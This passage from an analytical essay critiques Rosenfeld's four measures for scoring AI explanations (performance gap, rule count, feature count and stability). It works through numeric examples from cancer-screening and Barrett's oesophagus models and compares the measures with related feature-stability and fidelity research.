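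He also claims that his measures "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias" because they don't depend on the task or the explanation method. But a researcher can choose a measure that favors their own method as easily as they can choose a user study that does. One common way to score an explanation is to alter the features it ranks as important and see how much the prediction changes. Rawal and colleagues warn that such scores may simply favor explanation methods that also work by altering features.

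Rosenfeld's medical work with Sehgal and colleagues shows what a user study can add. Their decision tree for spotting dysplasia was 92% accurate, but the trainees and students who learned it averaged only 66%. Someone who called every video normal would have scored 57.5%, since 23 of the 40 patients had no dysplasia. The trainees caught 83% of dysplasia cases after the lesson, up from 71%, but their overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. The students mainly raised fewer false alarms, correctly identifying 49% of the normal cases, up from 31%.

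The tree probably worked less well for beginners because it relies on the user to judge whether the tissue looks abnormal. Its 92% came from specialists' judgments. A measure based only on the tree's size and faithfulness would give it the same high score whether the user was a specialist or a student.

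## The four measures: performance difference, rules, features and stability

Rosenfeld proposes four separate measures in place of the single score of 2019. D is the difference in performance between the agent and a more transparent model, R is the number of rules in the explanation, F is the number of features the explanation is based on, and S is the explanation's stability when the data change slightly. The designer subtracts a penalty for each of R, F and S from the agent's performance.

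### D: performance difference

Rosenfeld assumes that designers choose black boxes because they perform better than transparent models. He intends D to show whether the improvement justifies the loss of transparency. He writes the difference as δ and gives two examples using XYZ's black box, which is 99.5% accurate. To justify the black box, δ has to be less than 0.04 if the best transparent model is 95.5% accurate, or less than 0.005 if a model based on constructed features is 99% accurate.

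In these examples δ can't be the measured gap, because the measured gaps are exactly 0.04 and 0.005. It has to be a price that the designer puts on opacity, meaning the accuracy she would give up for a model that people can read. She should use the black box only if

$$P_b - \delta > P_t$$

where $P_b$ is the performance of the black box and $P_t$ that of the transparent model. At a price of 0.02, XYZ would keep its black box over the 95.5% model but give it up for the 99% model. That price means accepting up to 20 more missed cancers in every 1,000.

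Elsewhere, though, Rosenfeld uses δ for the measured gap. He writes that any δ above a trivial value shows that the explanation and the agent differ, and that when δ is zero the designer should use the transparent model. If δ is instead the penalty for opacity, a value of zero leads to the opposite advice, because the designer should then choose the black box however small its advantage.

It is also unclear which two models to compare. In one place, D is the performance gap between the black box and the best transparent model, and in another it is the gap between the black box and the logic presented as the explanation. If XYZ showed doctors a small tree that imitates the black box and is 93% accurate, the second gap would be 0.065 even though the first is 0.04.

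Rosenfeld also says that two models with a gap of zero are equivalent, which is wrong. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 scans into cancer and no cancer, and each makes five errors, on different scans. Both are 99.5% accurate, yet they disagree on ten scans. If all five of the black box's errors affect one ethnic minority and the other model's errors do not, a regulator who studies the transparent model will miss the bias. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap only sets a lower limit on disagreement:

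$$|P_b - P_t| \;\le\; \text{share of cases where the models disagree} \;\le\; (1-P_b)+(1-P_t)$$

XYZ's black box and the 95.5% model must disagree on at least 40 scans in 1,000, and could disagree on 50. A large performance gap therefore proves that an explanation doesn't match the agent. A gap of zero doesn't prove that they match, but it is still a good reason to replace the black box with the transparent model, since overall accuracy would not suffer.

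Rosenfeld describes D as similar to a disagreement measure proposed in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and two co-authors, 2017). That measure applies to a set of if-then rules that approximates a black box. For each rule, it counts the cases that meet the rule's conditions but that the black box labels differently from the rule, then adds up the counts. It compares the two models' answers rather than their accuracy, so a measure of this kind would detect the ten scans that D misses.

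They tested the method on a neural network that labeled people as depressed or healthy, using the records of about 33,000 people. Rules averaging ten conditions agreed with the network about 85% of the time. In a study with 33 participants, people who saw rules from this method answered 94.5% of questions correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two older methods. But judging by the sample question, participants had to work out what followed from the rules on the screen, so they could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network in roughly one case in seven.

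Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as in Rudin's rearrest example. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (matching predictions) from internal fidelity (matching the decision process). One way to check internal fidelity is to compare how the two models rank the features by importance. D is weaker than either check because it only compares how often each model is right.

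### R: number of rules

The cost for R depends on the number of rules, a free allowance $c$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times \max(\text{number of rules} - c,\ 0)$$

The default allowance is one rule. In Rosenfeld's example, the weight is 0.005 and the explanation has five rules, so four rules are above the allowance and the penalty is 0.02. With an allowance of five, the penalty would start at the sixth rule.

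The weight sets the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies an extra rule. At 0.005, that minimum is half a percentage point. A five-rule model that finds 95.5% of cancers scores 0.935, while a one-rule model that finds 94% scores 0.940. The shorter model therefore scores higher, although it misses 15 more cancers in every 1,000.

Rosenfeld justifies the penalty with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. He also cites Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton's work on why simple rules can predict better than complex ones, which may fit the noise in a small dataset. But better prediction would already show up in the model's accuracy, and it isn't evidence about what people understand. Designers also usually choose a black box because the simpler model predicted less well.

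The number of rules depends on how they are written. The two-question tree for spotting dysplasia has three endpoints, and counting each as a rule gives a penalty of 0.01 at the default allowance. But the same logic can be written as a single rule, which has no penalty: the tissue is dysplastic if it has a nodule, an ulcer or an abnormal pattern, and otherwise it is not. R also ignores the length of each rule, whereas Lakkaraju and Caruana count the conditions inside the rules too. Instead of penalizing each rule, they have the user set a hard limit on the number of rules.

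R shows why not every decision tree should be called transparent. In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained a tree with 64,337 nodes and treated it as a transparent model that supplies perfect explanations. If every split has two branches, the tree contains 32,169 rules, far too many for anyone to read. At a weight of 0.005, the penalty for these rules would be about 161, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Any model with more than 200 rules above the allowance would score below zero, so a weight that suits small trees is useless for comparing large ones.

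### F: number of features

F uses the same formula but counts the model's inputs instead of its rules. Rosenfeld designed it for explanations that list the important features, on the assumption that a shorter list is clearer even if the user can't follow the model itself. He suggests an allowance of about seven might suit both F and R, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven". Miller was writing about limits such as how many items people can hold in immediate memory. A doctor with a printed list doesn't have to memorize it, so the right allowance could be quite different. Rosenfeld says the allowance needs further study.

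One of Rosenfeld's own medical projects produced a short list of features. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus* (Rosenfeld, Graham and colleagues, 2020) describes MARK-BE, a model for deciding who should have an endoscopy. The researchers started with 40 features from questionnaires completed by 1,299 patients. Nineteen features carried some information about the diagnosis, but many of these overlapped, and only eight had independent value: age, sex, smoking, waist circumference, stomach pain, heartburn, acidic taste and antireflux medication.

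A logistic regression on those eight features gave the best predictions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.86 on test data and 0.81 on 398 patients from a separate study. With an allowance of seven features and a weight of 0.005, the penalty is 0.005 for eight features and would be 0.165 for the full 40. A perfect model that used all 40 would therefore score only 0.835, below MARK-BE's 0.855 on the test data. Whether it is sensible to rank the models this way depends entirely on the weight.

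With only eight features, a doctor can also check each one. Frequent stomach pain, for example, was associated with a *lower* risk of Barrett's esophagus. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that this association came from a case-control population, in which researchers recruit patients and comparison subjects separately. A doctor who sees the feature on a short list can ask whether the association would hold for her own patients.

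Models with more variables have not clearly done better. White and Strauss Starling (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Incorporating Novel Barrett's Screening/Surveillance Tools into Clinical Practice*, list a tool with 211 variables that has an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81 and another with over 400 that has 0.84. The comparison is loose because the 211-variable tool predicts cancer, not Barrett's esophagus. They also report that gastroenterology societies don't recommend any of these tools, partly because someone has to enter the data by hand. For now, White and Strauss Starling favor tools whose inputs are already in patients' electronic records. F counts features without distinguishing those already in the records from those that must be entered by hand.

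Rosenfeld allows a constructed feature to count as a single feature if the intended user understands it as well as an ordinary one. Edges in an image could count as one feature even though they combine many pixels, and so could a person's driving style. Without the condition about the user, a designer could define a neural network's output as a feature called "risk score" and present the rule "if the risk score is above 0.5, diagnose cancer". That explanation would have only one rule and one feature, but the doctor wouldn't learn why the network produced that score. Applying the condition requires finding out what users understand, so the feature count depends partly on them.

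The problem is worse for very large models. A large language model has no list of rules to count, so R can only measure the length of a separate explanation of the model. F depends on the choice of unit. For a medical letter of 3,000 words in 150 sentences, F could be 3,000 if the unit is the word, 150 if it is the sentence, or 1 if it is the whole letter. At the same weight and allowance, the penalty would be about 15, 0.7 or zero, respectively.

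Counts are more useful when combined with a measure of agreement. Lakkaraju and Caruana plotted the agreement rate against the number of rules, which shows how much each additional rule improves the approximation. The same plot for a large model on one narrow task, such as sorting insurance claims, would show whether a short list of rules can reproduce its decisions. It would not show how the model makes those decisions or what it does on other tasks.

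### S: stability

To measure S, Rosenfeld proposes bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and generating an explanation from each. The changes should be small enough to leave the labels as they are. He then compares the explanations by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad S = \lambda \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

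Suppose one sample gives the features age, sex, waist and smoking, and another gives age, sex, waist and heartburn. The sets share three of their five distinct features, so the similarity is 0.6. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Software that always gives "age" as the explanation, whatever the agent does, has a perfect similarity of 1. S can also penalize a faithful explanation for the agent's instability, because if an agent retrained on a slightly different sample uses different features, a faithful explanation has to change too.

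Scrambling the training labels could detect software that always answers "age". If an explanation stays the same after researchers train the agent on scrambled labels, it does not depend on what the agent learned. Rosenfeld mentions this test, from Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps, but interprets the result backwards. He writes that a *lack* of similarity shows that the explanation is independent of the data.

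Jaccard similarity has its own weakness, because sets can overlap by chance. Two random choices of 8 features out of 10 have an average similarity of 0.67, while two random choices of 4 out of 40 average only 0.06. S therefore favors explanations that include most of the available features, which is the opposite of what F rewards. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. When each set has $k$ of the $n$ available features and the two sets share $r$, her index is

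$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

where $k^2/n$ is the overlap to expect by chance. Two sets of 8 out of 10 that share 6 features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 but an index of −0.25, slightly worse than chance. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, went further and developed a measure with confidence intervals, so that researchers can tell whether one method is really more stable than another. Rosenfeld cites their work but uses neither correction.

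In a later experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested two stability measures, MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity. Both record how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, with 0 meaning perfectly stable. The explanations from their large decision tree correctly scored 0. But when they replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise, which should have scored 1, the scores were 0.011 and 0.010. They blame the way the measures select nearby inputs. S works differently, so it doesn't necessarily share this flaw, but with Jaccard similarity it would give a fairly good score to random choices of 8 features out of 10.

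### The follow-up work of 2024

Rosenfeld helped develop F and S further in two papers. *An algorithm to optimize explainability using feature ensembles* (2024) introduces OFEE, which combines several sets of selected features by taking their intersections. For example, if one method selects age, waist and smoking, another selects age, waist and heartburn, and a third selects age, waist and sex, the intersection is age and waist.

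OFEE searches for the best balance between performance and explainability, where explainability can mean either a small set of features or a stable one. On nine standard datasets, it outperformed other feature selection algorithms by an average of over 8% with the first definition and over 7% with the second. These gains show that the optimization works by its own criteria, but neither criterion measures whether people understand the resulting models any better.

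The second paper, *A new definition for feature selection stability analysis* (Lazebnik and Rosenfeld, 2024), distinguishes three kinds of stability by what changes in the data table. Record stability concerns changes in the rows, as when XYZ retrains its agent on other patients. S measures this kind. Feature stability concerns changes in the columns, as when a hospital doesn't record some of the fields. Lyapunov stability concerns changes in both at once. During 2020, for example, Israel's data on COVID-19 patients grew while the definition of life-threatening illness changed three times. The name comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time, but Lazebnik and Rosenfeld know of no exact mathematical equivalence.

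They calculated all three on 90 real datasets with eight feature selection algorithms. Record and feature stability differed significantly for all eight algorithms, record and Lyapunov stability for seven, and feature and Lyapunov stability for six. They then generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each of several problems, including drift, in which the distribution of the data changes over time. The average scores were:

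| Artificial data | Record | Feature | Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 0.708 | 0.842 | 0.488 |
| Sudden drift | 0.806 | 0.891 | 0.585 |
| Missing values | 0.407 | 0.882 | 0.392 |

Lazebnik and Rosenfeld reason that a measure should react to drift but not to missing values. They therefore conclude that Lyapunov stability is best for detecting drift, because it has the lowest scores, and that feature stability is best for missing values, because it has the highest. However, Lyapunov stability is lowest and feature stability highest in every row, which suggests that one measure simply gives lower scores than the other. The Lyapunov score is also lower for missing values than for either kind of drift, so a user can't infer drift from a low score alone. Comparing otherwise identical datasets with and without drift would be a better test.

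### Who sets the weights

Rosenfeld suggests that researchers could combine the four measures into composite scores, but he doesn't give a formula. An obvious formula would subtract penalties for R, F and S from performance. High accuracy could then compensate for a very unstable explanation, whereas in the 2019 score a zero on a required goal makes the total zero. Subtraction also wouldn't guarantee faithfulness. An imitation gets a perfect result on all four measures if it uses one rule and one feature, is as accurate as the black box and never changes, even if it disagrees with the black box on some cases and gives the wrong reasons for the rest.

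The claim that the measures are immune to confirmation bias is hard to reconcile with the choices they leave open. Rosenfeld recommends user studies to settle the acceptable gap and the weights, and further studies for the allowance. Any bias in those studies would carry over into the scores. The choices can also decide which explanation wins. Suppose XYZ compares model A, which is 99% accurate and has 12 rules, with model B, which is 95.5% accurate and has 3:

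| Penalty weight | Free allowance | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.935 | 0.945 |
| 0.005 | 7 | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.968 | 0.951 |

A researcher who prefers A can get the result they want by raising the allowance or lowering the weight, and both changes are easy to defend. Fixing the values before seeing any results would prevent this, but Rosenfeld doesn't require it.

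There is still no standard set of measures to adopt instead. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which to use, and they still consider tests on people the best way to tell whether an explanation helps.
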